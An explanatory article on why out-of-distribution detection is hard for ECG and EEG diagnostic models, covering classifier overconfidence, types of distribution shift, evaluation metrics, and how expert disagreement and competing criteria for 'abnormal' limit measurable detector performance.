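# Why out-of-distribution detection is hard in medical signals: noise, disputed definitions of abnormal, and false alarms on normal recordings

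## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why would a diagnostic model need it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in machine learning means recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. A diagnostic model for heart or brain signals is trained on a finite collection of recordings from particular patients and machines, covering a particular list of diseases. It can be very accurate on similar recordings, but its answers on dissimilar ones may be close to worthless even if nothing about them looks wrong. An OOD detector is a second piece of software that runs before or alongside the diagnostic model and flags recordings that appear unfamiliar, so that the system can withhold the diagnosis or send the recording to a person.

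The problem became more pressing as such models reached patients. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review from July 2026, describes commercial products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared and that academic hospitals increasingly use. In *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems*, Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) attributed the slow uptake of medical AI largely to clinicians' unmet needs, including the handling of unknown medical conditions and openness about a system's limits.

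### The signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage that appears on the skin as electrical current spreads through the heart muscle. Each beat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. A lead is the voltage difference between electrodes or combinations of electrodes, and each lead gives one view of this activity. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, six of which (V1 to V6) come from electrodes across the chest, while a smartwatch ECG has one lead.

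An electroencephalogram (EEG) similarly records the brain, using electrodes on the scalp to pick up the summed activity of groups of neurons in the cortex. *Advanced Neuromonitoring Modalities on the Horizon* explains that each EEG trace, or channel, is the difference between the signals from two electrodes, or between one electrode and a reference signal. Changing the reference therefore changes the traces even if the brain's activity stays the same. The same paper notes that whether a waveform counts as normal depends on the patient's age and medication, and on whether the patient is awake.

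The photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical pulse signal, not an electrical one. A small lamp shines into the skin and a sensor measures the light that comes back. Arterial blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the reflected light dips with every heartbeat, as *Optical Biosensors* describes.

All of these devices store a signal as a list of numbers, and the sampling rate is how many numbers they store per second. *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis* (Kind, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that stationary hospital ECG machines reach 1,000 samples per second (1,000 Hz), most wearable ECG devices use 200 to 512 Hz to save battery and storage, and wearable PPG sensors use 21 to 64 Hz. A recording can last seconds or weeks, so models usually work on short pieces, called windows. A ten-second window of a 12-lead ECG at 500 Hz holds 12 × 5,000 = 60,000 numbers.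 *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) used two-second EEG windows with 19 channels at 100 Hz, or 3,800 numbers per window. An adhesive ECG patch worn for 14 days yields about 121,000 ten-second windows from one patient.

### From a window to a diagnosis

A classifier maps windows of a signal to labels. *Failures Reveal What Metrics Miss* (2026) represents an ECG recording as a grid of C leads by T samples, which the classifier turns into L numbers between 0 and 1, one for each diagnosis on its list. A separate cut-off for each diagnosis then turns the number into a yes or a no. The classifier is most often a convolutional neural network. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes how these networks stack layers of filters so that later layers respond to more complex features of the waveform. Training adjusts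 the filters until the outputs match the labels doctors gave the training recordings.

The list of labels stays fixed after training. *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks* describes a system in clinical use whose rhythm classifier was trained on more than a million ECGs. The classifier labels every ten seconds of a recording with some combination of sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), atrial fibrillation or flutter, other fast rhythms from the upper chambers, atrioventricular block, ventricular tachycardia, and noise. If a rhythm isn't on that list, the classifier can only give it one of those labels or no label.

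Many classifiers have no "none" option. Their last step is the softmax function, which takes one raw score z per label and divides exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all labels, so the results always add up to 1. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 94%, 5% and 2% (after rounding), whether the window held a heartbeat or a loose cable. With separate yes/no outputs, the total need not be 1, and *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* proposes treating "no" on every label as the sign of an unknown rhythm. This works only if every output is low for an unfamiliar window, which ordinary training gives no reason to expect.

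A classifier is often highly confident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data because its confidence rises with distance from the boundary between the known labels, and such inputs can lie very far from that boundary. Suppose a classifier has to separate normal beats from bundle branch block, a conduction delay that widens the QRS complex, and training has led it to rely on width alone. Let its probability of block be 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 120)/10)), where w is the width in milliseconds. A beat 120 ms wide gets 50%. An extra beat that starts in the lower chambers and is 160 ms wide gets 98%, even though no such beat was in the training data. A movement artefact 200 ms wide gets 99.97%.

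Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because training only required it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) advise against relying on a classifier's own confidence in medicine, because in earlier work classifiers assigned high confidence to regions with no training data.

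Heartbeat classifiers can also be confident about beat types they were not trained on. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, trained classifiers with some beat types left out, then compared softmax confidence on familiar and omitted beats. On one public database, the familiar beat got the higher confidence in only 70 to 72% of random pairings. On another, where the omitted type was the premature atrial beat, the figure was 14%, so the omitted beats usually got more confidence than the familiar ones. This may be because a premature atrial beat differs from a normal one mainly in arriving early, and the windows, only about one heartbeat long, captured little of that timing.

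ECG software already in use makes similar errors. *Asymptomatic WPW Pattern Detected by School ECG Screening* describes 18 Romanian schoolchildren with the Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, the mark of an extra electrical pathway in the heart. The automated reading never identified the pattern. It suggested a conduction delay in five children, a deviated heart axis in three, and a heart attack or poor blood supply in one. The paper does not say that the software was a neural network, or that the pattern was missing from the diagnoses it could give, so this example doesn't establish why the errors occurred.

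### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A window is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population, equipment and conditions as the training data, and OOD if it comes from a different source. Li and colleagues divide OOD inputs into the usual two kinds. Under covariate shift, the signal's appearance changes but the correct label stays the same. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, so the classifier has no correct label to give.

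Bomatter and Gouk produced a clear case of covariate shift using EEG windows that a classifier sorts into normal and abnormal. They resampled the windows to 200 Hz for a model that expected 100 Hz, which made the same brain activity look smoother and slower without changing any patient's diagnosis. Accuracy was 80.5% on the original windows and 67.5% on the originals and altered copies together. Since the two halves were equal in size, accuracy on the altered copies must have been about 54.5%, not much better than chance.

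In *ADAPTOOD*, Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five kinds of shift that occur outside the laboratory: in the population, in the sensor, in how common each diagnosis is, over time as medical practice changes, and in context, such as rest versus exercise or surgery. They note that several tend to occur together, as when a model trained on young adults is used on elderly patients with a different device. Zadorozhny and colleagues instead group shifts by clinical cause: patients whom the original study excluded, patients on a different treatment, and patients with a new disease, for which their example is COVID-19.

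Some cases fit neither covariate nor semantic shift. In an adult, inverted T waves in leads V1 to V3 are often abnormal and can suggest an inherited disease of the heart muscle. They can be normal in a young teenager, according to *The adolescent athlete's heart*, which cites a study that found them in 8.4% of children under 14 but only 1.7% of those over 14. The Brazilian cardiology society's guideline on ECG reports, *Diretriz da Sociedade Brasileira de Cardiologia sobre a Análise* (2022), lists inverted T waves in V1 to V4 as a normal finding up to the age of 12. The waveform and the label "normal" both occur in the adult training data, but the rule that connects them changes with age.

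An OOD input is also not the same as an anomaly. Li and colleagues reserve "anomaly" and "outlier" for inputs that differ strongly from most other data, which can include rare but genuine members of the training distribution. An unusual rhythm found in five of 20,000 training recordings is an anomaly but still in-distribution.

### Scores, thresholds and how to measure them

Nearly all detectors use a function s(x) to assign each window x a number, called the OOD score, and flag the window if s(x) exceeds a threshold t. The score might be the window's distance from the centre of the training data, or a measure of how improbable the window is. The scoring methods differ greatly, but the metrics below apply to all of them.

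Take six windows. Four are ID, with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two are OOD, with scores 4 and 8.

- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD window outscores a randomly chosen ID one. There are 4 × 2 = 8 possible pairs. The OOD window with score 8 wins all four of its pairs and the one with score 4 wins three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of ID windows that the detector wrongly flags. With t = 3.5 it flags one of the four, the window with score 6, so the rate is 25%.
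- **Coverage** is the share of all windows that still get a diagnosis. With t = 3.5 the detector flags three of the six, so coverage is 50%.

Raising t to 7 reduces the false positive rate to zero and increases coverage to 83%, but the OOD window with score 4 is no longer flagged. The AUROC is 0.875 at either threshold because it measures only the ordering of scores, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how many flags to expect on a working day.

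A designer usually has no OOD examples for choosing t, because nobody knows what will turn up. Designers therefore commonly set t to give an acceptable false positive rate on ID data. Bomatter and Gouk aimed for 1% with their best detector, which implies 99% coverage, and coverage on unaltered test windows was close to that, at 98.5%. When altered copies made up half of the test set, coverage fell to 49.5%, about what you would expect from a detector that removes nearly all of the altered half.

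**Kappa** measures how much the people who supply the labels agree, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two cardiologists each read 100 ECGs. They both call the same 5 abnormal and the same 85 normal, and they disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those abnormal. They agree on 90% of the ECGs, but because each calls 10% abnormal, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance alone. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is mediocre despite the 90% agreement.

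### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When a monitoring system flags a recording, a nurse may think that the patient is ill, that the electrode has slipped, that the recording is unlike those the model was trained on, or that the model's diagnosis is uncertain. Each of these calls for a different response, and any combination of them can be true of the same recording.

The most important distinction here is between illness and unfamiliarity to the model. The table uses a hypothetical classifier trained on ECGs from adults with healthy hearts and adults with various diseases, but none with thickened heart muscle (hypertrophy).

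| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Clean ECG of a healthy adult on the hospital's usual machine | ECG of a healthy ten-year-old, with inverted T waves in V1 to V3 |
| **Abnormal** | Clean ECG of an adult with bundle branch block, a disease in the training data | Clean ECG of an adult with thickened heart muscle, a disease absent from the training data |

A perfect OOD detector flags every case in the right-hand column and no others. It therefore flags the healthy child but not the adult with bundle branch block, so anyone who reads a flag as a sign of illness will misjudge both patients.

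Current models can have trouble with children's ECGs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Cross-Modal Fusion for Adult-to-Pediatric ECG Transfer*, ran four pretrained ECG models, without further training, on a Chinese collection of ECGs from children up to age 14. When the models scored the ECGs for the label "normal", children with that label outscored children without it 46% to 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their own model, pretrained on a largely adult collection, rose to 80% after a short round of training with up to 50 examples of each label. Age may not be the whole explanation, since the hospital, the equipment and the mapping of diagnoses also changed. Still, a detector should guard against cases like this, where an adult-trained model cannot tell which children are normal.

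Whether the signal is usable is also a separate question. In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, clinicians labelled 984 ECG segments and noted some noise in 263 of them. They declined to give a rhythm for only 87 segments, 85 of them because of noise, so most noisy segments were still readable, at least for rhythm. Noise need not be OOD either, since the ambulatory platform with "noise" on its list of labels learned from examples of it. The healthy child's ECG can be OOD even if the recording is technically flawless.

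The distinction research papers most often blur is between an unfamiliar input and an unsure model. A model can be unsure about an ordinary borderline case and confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on. Bomatter and Gouk compared the two on the EEG windows resampled to 200 Hz. As an OOD score, the classifier's top probability had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered windows than the originals. A score from a second network, trained on EEG windows without diagnoses, reached 0.99. On unaltered windows, the classifier's top probability was a good guide to which diagnoses would be right, except at the very highest confidence. The second network's score was a poor guide to accuracy, although accuracy did drop among the 1% of windows with the most extreme scores. A low OOD score therefore does not mean the diagnosis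 is correct.

In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026), Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues built filters that reject both noisy recordings and recordings of unseen diseases, and they state that a rejected recording may still be clinically relevant. Their filter gives a single score for both problems, so it doesn't distinguish a loose electrode, which needs reattaching, from an unknown disease, which needs a cardiologist. In an earlier paper, *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025), the group suggested adding a motion sensor to tell noise from disease so that the system could respond differently to each.

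### What counts as familiar is a choice

Whether a recording counts as unlike the training data depends as much on which data the designer chose as the reference as on the recording itself. Some ECG researchers train the detector only on healthy recordings, so every disease is a deviation and the detector also serves as a crude test for illness. Ibrahim and colleagues instead count healthy ECGs and all the diseases in the classifier's training set as in-distribution (ID). Their filter is meant to let recordings of those diseases through because the classifier can identify them.

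Whether a flagged recording counts as an error depends on which recordings are treated as in-distribution. Suppose 100 windows include 70 from healthy people, 20 from patients with diseases the classifier knows, and 10 from patients with a disease it does not know, and a detector flags exactly the 30 windows from patients. If only healthy recordings are in-distribution, the detector makes no errors. If the known diseases are in-distribution too, it still catches all 10 unseen cases but also flags 20 of the 90 in-distribution windows, a false positive rate of 22%. Flagging an ECG with bundle branch block can therefore count as a correct detection in one study and a false alarm in another, so published scores from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

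Designers also have to set other boundaries between ID and OOD. For signal quality, Ibrahim and colleagues used a database with three grades and accepted the middle one, in which the QRS complexes are reliable but finer detail is not. They counted a ten-second window as anomalous if at least one second of it had the worst grade. A designer who needs the shape of the T wave might well reject the middle grade too. Zadorozhny and colleagues, who worked with intensive-care records rather than waveforms, used patients on their last day in the unit as the reference. Their best detector almost perfectly separated this group from patients four or five days from discharge, so the same patient could be OOD at that point and ID by the last day.

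Even a second dataset may not be OOD. Bomatter and Gouk used one EEG collection with labels for normal and abnormal, and another with labels for dementia. They note that a recording from the first could in principle have a dementia label too, so recordings from the second are not necessarily OOD for a model trained on the first. Using only healthy recordings as the reference avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which recordings are healthy, and specialists often disagree.

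## Why do experts and written criteria disagree about what is abnormal?

The word "abnormal" has three meanings in medicine. It can mean that a value is rare among healthy people, that a recording meets a written criterion (such as an item on a professional society's list of worrying ECG findings), or that a disease produced the recording. These meanings often conflict, so a researcher who trains a detector on "normal" recordings, or tests it on "abnormal" ones, has to choose one.

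### Rare values

Clinicians usually judge rarity against a reference range, the interval that holds the middle 95% of values from healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside the range for any one measurement. The share with at least one value out of range grows with the number of measurements. With 20 independent measurements, about 64% of healthy people (1 − 0.95^20) would have at least one "abnormal" value. Real ECG measurements are correlated (a wider QRS complex also lengthens the QT interval, which contains it), so the true share is between 5% and 64%.

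An OOD detector with a threshold that passes 95% of ID windows works like a reference range for the whole signal.

A range also depends on which healthy people supplied the values. *ECG findings in competitive rowers* (Wasfy, DeLuca and colleagues, 2015) reports 12-lead ECGs from 330 college rowers. Of these rowers, 51% had a slow resting heart rate and 42% had incomplete right bundle branch block, a minor conduction delay. Among the men, 51% had QRS complexes tall enough to suggest a thickened left ventricle, compared with 8% of the women. A reference range from sedentary adults would exclude many of these rowers, and a range that pooled the sexes would exclude far more men than women.

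### Written criteria for athletes' ECGs

Hard training changes the heart, and some of the changes look like disease on an ECG. Cardiologists have therefore written separate criteria for athletes and revised them several times. In *The Validity of Adding ECG to the Preparticipation Screening of Athletes*, Alattar and Maffulli (2014) describe how researchers originally classed the ECGs of 402 out of 1,005 highly trained athletes as abnormal. Under the European Society of Cardiology's revised 2010 criteria, only 110 of those 402 were abnormal. The other 292 showed nothing worse than tall QRS complexes or early repolarisation, a raised segment just after the QRS complex.

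In 2013 another group published the Seattle criteria, which class still more findings as normal. Wasfy and colleagues applied both sets to their rowers and found that 47% of the ECGs were abnormal under the 2010 European criteria, compared with 4% under the Seattle criteria. Only one rower turned out to have a true pathology, an extra electrical pathway of the kind that causes the Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, and that ECG was abnormal under both sets. In the other group of athletes, only 11% of ECGs were abnormal under the 2010 criteria. The mix of sports and differences in how strictly the readers applied the criteria may each explain part of the gap between the two groups.

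Suppose a detector reproduces the European labels without error. It flags 155 of the 330 rowers (47%). Under the Seattle labels, 13 rowers are abnormal and 317 are normal. If all 13 are among the 155, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from the published percentages, the detector catches every abnormal case but also flags 142 of the 317 normal ones. Its false positive rate against the Seattle labels is then 45%, even though it makes no errors against the European labels. If the two sets of criteria were two human readers, their kappa would be 0.09, barely above chance.

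Criteria that flag fewer healthy athletes may also miss more disease. Halasz, Capelli and colleagues (2025), in *The diagnostic accuracy of contemporary ECG interpretation criteria in risk stratification*, examined 506 competitive athletes over 35, each of whom had an ECG, an exercise test and a heart ultrasound. The false positive rate was 30.4% under the 2010 European criteria, 21.9% under the Seattle criteria and 15% under the 2017 International criteria, the newest of the three. Sensitivity, the share of diseased athletes whose ECG counted as abnormal, was 85% under the European and Seattle criteria and 62% under the International criteria.

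The drop in sensitivity is based on only 13 athletes with a condition linked to sudden cardiac death. The published percentages correspond to detecting 11 and 8 of them, but the paper's case-by-case list gives 10 and 6. The 95% confidence intervals for the published percentages overlap heavily, running from 55% to 98% and from 32% to 86%. The loss of sensitivity is therefore plausible but uncertain, while the halving of false positives is well supported.

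A small change in a cut-off can change whether many people are classified as abnormal. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and doctors correct it for heart rate. With the 2010 criteria's cut-offs of 440 ms for men and 460 ms for women, 29 of the 506 athletes had a prolonged interval. Raising the cut-offs to 470 and 480 ms reduced that number to one.

The two doctors who read these ECGs agreed closely whichever criteria they used, with kappa between 0.88 and 0.92. Almost all of the disagreement in this study came from differences between the criteria.

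Defining abnormal as diseased isn't necessarily better than using the criteria, because an ECG often doesn't show whether a person has a disease. Three of the 13 athletes in the case-by-case list had ECGs that were normal under all three sets of criteria, but two of them had a widened aorta and one had a severely leaking aortic valve. Under each set, at least 90% of the athletes with abnormal ECGs had none of the conditions the doctors were looking for.

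### Two cardiologists, one heart rhythm

Many recordings have no clear measurement to compare with a criterion, so an expert decides the label. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* (Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2024) measured how well two such experts agreed. Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. In the SAFER screening study, 2,141 people aged 65 or over recorded 30-second single-lead ECGs at home by holding a small device between their thumbs, four times a day for one, two or four weeks.

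An algorithm picked out the abnormal ECGs, and a nurse excluded participants whose ECGs showed no sign of possible atrial fibrillation (AF). Two highly experienced cardiologists then independently reviewed the ECGs of the remaining 190 people and chose between "AF", "non-AF" and "cannot exclude AF" for each person. One cardiologist diagnosed AF in 72 people and the other in 50, and both diagnosed it in 44. For 31 people, one cardiologist diagnosed AF and the other ruled it out. This disagreement matters because the usual treatment for AF is a blood-thinning drug that can cause bleeding.

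Hibbitt and colleagues measured agreement between the two cardiologists with a weighted kappa that counted AF versus non-AF as a complete disagreement and any disagreement involving "cannot exclude AF" as a partial one. Kappa was 0.48 per person and 0.58 per ECG, across the 1,843 ECGs that both cardiologists had labelled. It was 0.61 on ECGs of adequate quality but 0.17 on the 139 low-quality ones, which is not much better than chance.

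That comparison is partly circular, because an ECG counted as low quality if the algorithm or either cardiologist rated it that way, and a cardiologist who calls a trace unreadable is already disagreeing with one who diagnoses AF from it. But agreement was also lower on low-quality ECGs when the researchers used the algorithm's rating alone, so circularity can't be the whole explanation. The cardiologists also agreed more often about people with more adequate ECGs, giving the same diagnosis to 80% of those with at least 67 and 53% of those with fewer.

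Experts agree much more often on standard 12-lead ECGs. Hibbitt and colleagues cite an earlier AF screening trial, SAFE, in which cardiologists disagreed on only 7 of 2,592 ECGs, an agreement of 99.7%. They caution that 93% of those ECGs were normal, against fewer than 1% in their own study, SAFER. The agreement in SAFE was still well above chance. If each cardiologist called 93% of the ECGs normal, they would agree on 87% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.98. But the many normal ECGs made the task easier than in SAFER, where an algorithm and a nurse had already removed most of the easy cases.

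A fairer comparison, also cited by Hibbitt and colleagues, used both kinds of ECG from the same hospital patients. For diagnosing supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers, kappa was 0.97 with 12 leads and 0.76 with one, so the number of leads affects agreement. Earlier studies of AF on single-lead ECGs reported kappas from 0.28 to 0.94, and the two lowest came from studies outside hospitals. A designer who wants labels for smartwatch recordings should expect agreement closer to SAFER's than to SAFE's.

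### Removing the noise

In SAFER, experts disagreed more on noisy recordings, but those recordings could also have come from patients who were harder to diagnose. *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* (Kulick-Soper, Shinohara and colleagues, 2022) partly addressed this problem by comparing EEGs from the same intensive-care patients with and without muscle activity. It included 30 patients on ventilators with suspected seizures, whose doctors had given them a paralysing drug because movement was obscuring the EEG.

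Four epilepsy specialists looked for epileptiform discharges, brief sharp waveforms that suggest a tendency to seizures. They read each patient's EEG from before the drug, then the same EEG after software had removed some of the artefact, and separately the EEG from after the drug had paralysed the patient. Agreement between the specialists, measured by kappa, was 0.10 on the raw EEGs, 0.26 after the software and 0.51 after paralysis. The improvement with software could be chance (p = 0.053), but the improvement with paralysis is unlikely to be (p = 0.001).

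The software's benefit depended on the type of artefact. In the 15 patients with heavy, continuous muscle activity, the software raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.63, as much as paralysis did. In the other 15, where the main problem was sudden muscle jerks, kappa stayed slightly below zero with the software and reached 0.40 only after paralysis.

Noise mostly made the specialists miss discharges. Before paralysis, they caught 41% of the EEGs that had discharges according to the hospital's final report, and after paralysis they caught 72%. Their specificity, the share of discharge-free EEGs they read correctly, fell from 85% to 75%, but this change could be due to chance. According to the same report, 17 of the 30 patients had discharges. Because discharges were so common in this group, a detector designed to find only rare patterns would have had the wrong target.

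The study is limited because the readers saw different hours of EEG before and after the drug, and the patients' brain activity may have changed in between. Doctors had found all 30 cases unreadable, so the kappa for ordinary EEGs should be well above 0.10 even without the drug.

### Different thresholds or different eyes?

Even after paralysis, kappa was only 0.51. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from how strict each reader is. Two specialists might both think a waveform is 50% likely to be an epileptiform discharge, but if one says yes to anything above 30% and the other only to anything above 70%, they will give it opposite labels. Readers may instead perceive the same waveform differently, with one judging it 20% likely to be a discharge and the other 80%. An engineer can correct for differences in strictness with one number per reader, but this won't correct for differences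 in perception.

*Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020) describes a study designed to tell these apart. Experts first marked 87,636 possible discharges in 991 EEGs. The researchers grouped these by shape, kept one from each group and added 660 waveforms from EEGs with no reported discharges. Eight experts then voted on whether each of the resulting 13,262 waveforms was a discharge. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 72% (kappa 0.49) and ranged from 38% to 87%.

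The researchers then fitted one statistical model to all the experts' votes. The model used features of a waveform's shape, such as its height and the steepness of its slopes, to estimate the probability that an expert would call it a discharge. Each expert was given a separate threshold on that probability, and the best-fitting thresholds ranged from 0.24 to 0.82. With these thresholds, the model reproduced a median of 80% of an expert's votes. Fitting a separate model to each expert did no better, which suggests that the experts weighed the same features and differed mainly in strictness.

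I don't think this is a full explanation, since one vote in five still didn't fit. All but two of the study's experts had also trained at the same institution, which could make their perception unusually similar.

A larger study with a wider range of experts, *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), reached the same conclusion. Thirty experts from 18 institutions together labelled 50,697 ten-second EEG segments as a seizure, one of four rhythmic or periodic patterns that can accompany brain injury, or "other". Pairs of experts agreed on 52% of segments, with a kappa of 0.42.

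The study compared each expert's true positive rate with their false positive rate to separate strictness from skill. Experts who differ only in strictness lie on one curve, because a more lenient reader catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. A more skilled expert would lie above that curve. A single curve accounted for a median of 95% of the variation in these rates. For precision and sensitivity, it accounted for 75%, so differences in strictness again explain most of the disagreement but not all of it.

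Skill matters more when readers' training differs. Harid (2022) measured readers' thresholds separately from their noise (the uncertainty in their judgements) and found that novices had more noise. The median AUROC was 0.735 for novices, 0.852 for experienced non-experts and 0.891 for experts. Labels from cheaper, less experienced readers therefore contain errors that adjusting the threshold will not remove.

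### Why written criteria don't settle it

Written criteria did not improve agreement between experts in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts* (Yuan, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), though a shared rule should help if experts differ mainly in strictness. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN) lists six criteria, such as a sharp peak or a slow wave after it, and classes a waveform as epileptiform if it meets at least four. Nine experts labelled 200 waveforms by eye, then labelled them again at least 30 days later while ticking the criteria that applied. Agreement beyond chance, measured with a statistic related to kappa, was 0.48 the first time and 0.47 the second.

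One reason is that the experts disagreed about whether waveforms met the individual criteria. Agreement was 0.58 on whether a slow wave followed, but only 0.27 on whether the waveform's duration differed from the background. The experts also knew the criteria and may have been using them all along.

Applying the criteria more strictly increased agreement but caused the panel to miss more true discharges. Recalculating the labels as if a waveform had to meet five criteria raised agreement to 0.59, and requiring all six raised it to 0.78. But the panel's majority label caught only 45% of the true discharges with five criteria and 15% with six, compared with 74% when the experts decided for themselves. Readers who call nearly everything normal will agree with one another most of the time, so high agreement alone doesn't show that labels are good.

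*Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus* reports a similar difficulty with prolonged seizures that cause no convulsions. Two readers using the same written criteria reached a kappa of 0.55 and scored 107 of 469 EEGs differently. A third of these disagreements involved the criterion for rhythmic slow activity, typically because one reader saw a fluctuating rhythm where the other saw irregular slow waves. By contrast, most of the athlete criteria rely on intervals and voltages that a doctor can measure, which probably explains why two readers applied them so consistently.

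Experts don't always agree with themselves either. In *Intra-rater reliability in EEG interpretation by experts*, 13 experts read the same EEGs twice. They gave the same answer 90% of the time on epileptiform abnormalities and 82% of the time on other abnormalities.

Experts agree much more on some EEG findings than on others. The eight experts in the 2020 study agreed better on whether a whole EEG contained any discharges (kappa 0.69) than on single waveforms (0.49). *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) found 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus (prolonged seizures) across 1,528 EEGs, although a high raw percentage is easy to reach when most recordings contain no seizure. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, two readers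 classified 64 EEGs from 16 patients with kappas from 0.87 to 1.00. Agreement therefore depends on the question, the patients and how many borderline cases the researchers include.

### What disagreement does to a detector's score

Disagreement affects both the data used to train a detector and the data used to test it. If a designer trained only on the rowers' normal ECGs, there would be 175 to use under the European criteria and 317 under the Seattle criteria. The extra 142 contain findings that the European criteria class as abnormal, so a detector trained without them may flag healthy rowers as unfamiliar.

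The table shows how a detector would score if it reproduced one standard perfectly and a researcher graded it against another. For SAFER, "cannot exclude AF" counts as not AF, and the scores for the rowers rely on the earlier assumption about overlap.

| Detector reproduces | Researcher scores it against | Abnormal cases caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 European criteria | Seattle criteria | 13 of 13 (100%) | 142 of 317 (45%) |
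| Seattle criteria | 2010 European criteria | 13 of 155 (8%) | 0 of 175 (0%) |
| SAFER cardiologist 1 | SAFER cardiologist 2 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| SAFER cardiologist 2 | SAFER cardiologist 1 | 44 of 72 (61%) | 6 of 118 (5%) |

Label errors also put a ceiling on the AUROC. Let a be the share of windows labelled abnormal that are really normal, and b the share labelled normal that are really abnormal. Now take a detector that always scores truly abnormal windows higher than truly normal ones, and draw one window from each labelled group. If both labels are right, the detector orders the pair correctly. If one label is wrong, the two windows are really of the same kind, and the detector orders them "correctly" half the time. If both are wrong, it always appears to fail. Adding up these cases gives

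highest measurable AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = 1 − (a + b)/2.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows are truly abnormal. A reader misses 10 of them and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 normal windows as abnormal, an error rate of 5%. Of the 135 windows the reader labels abnormal, 45 are normal, so a = 0.33. Of the 865 labelled normal, 10 are abnormal, so b = 0.01. A perfect detector would score 0.83 against these labels. When true abnormalities are rarer, a larger share of the abnormal labels are wrong, and a perfect detector scores lower.

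This formula assumes that labelling errors are random. If they are systematic, a detector trained and tested on one reader's labels can learn that reader's habits and score above the ceiling, but it would score much lower against a second reader's labels. In *Interrater agreement of annotations of epileptiform discharges*, Svantesson, Eklund and Thordstein had two experts independently mark the discharges in one 78-minute EEG to study how differences between annotations affect neural networks. They note that a variable ground truth makes it hard to evaluate a classifier's performance.

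The ceiling doesn't apply to every OOD experiment. Tests of covariate shift usually have reliable labels, because the hospital and device each recording came from are documented. The ceiling applies when the OOD class is a disease, or when researchers use "abnormal" as a stand-in for OOD.

*Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (Toba, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) found less effect than this reasoning predicts. Three paediatric cardiologists read 310 test ECGs. Their first readings matched on 222, and they settled the other 88 by discussion. The study's model was right on 52% of ECGs in each group. But the researchers had set its threshold to catch 95% of abnormal ECGs, so it classified about 70% of all the ECGs as abnormal. Most of its errors were therefore false positives, which could easily hide any effect of disputed labels.

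### Better labels

The most common way to resolve disagreements is for the readers to discuss them, which is called adjudication. This can correct oversights, as in 34 of the 88 disputed children's ECGs, where at least one cardiologist had missed an abnormality of the ST segment or T wave. But adjudication produces a single label that doesn't record the disagreement, so a borderline ECG looks as certain as an obvious one. The cardiologists in that study could also see the ECG machine's automatic diagnosis while reading, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

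Another option is to take the majority of several independent labels. If each reader is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. Real readers share some errors, so the gain is smaller. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* describes agreement between at least two of three experts as the traditional standard for EEG, and *Moving the field forward* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires three readers before it approves an algorithm. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found about seven readers to be best, and a related study in which a model performed best when trained on the average of at least ten.

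The rule for combining labels matters as much as the number of readers. *Moving the field forward* lists four rules used for epileptiform discharges: unanimous agreement, a minimum number of votes, reconciliation between reviewers, and a single reader. In SAFER, 44 people were counted as having AF if both cardiologists had to agree, and 78 if one was enough. Yuan and colleagues point out that requiring stronger consensus removes doubtful waveforms and makes performance look better, although doctors still encounter them in practice.

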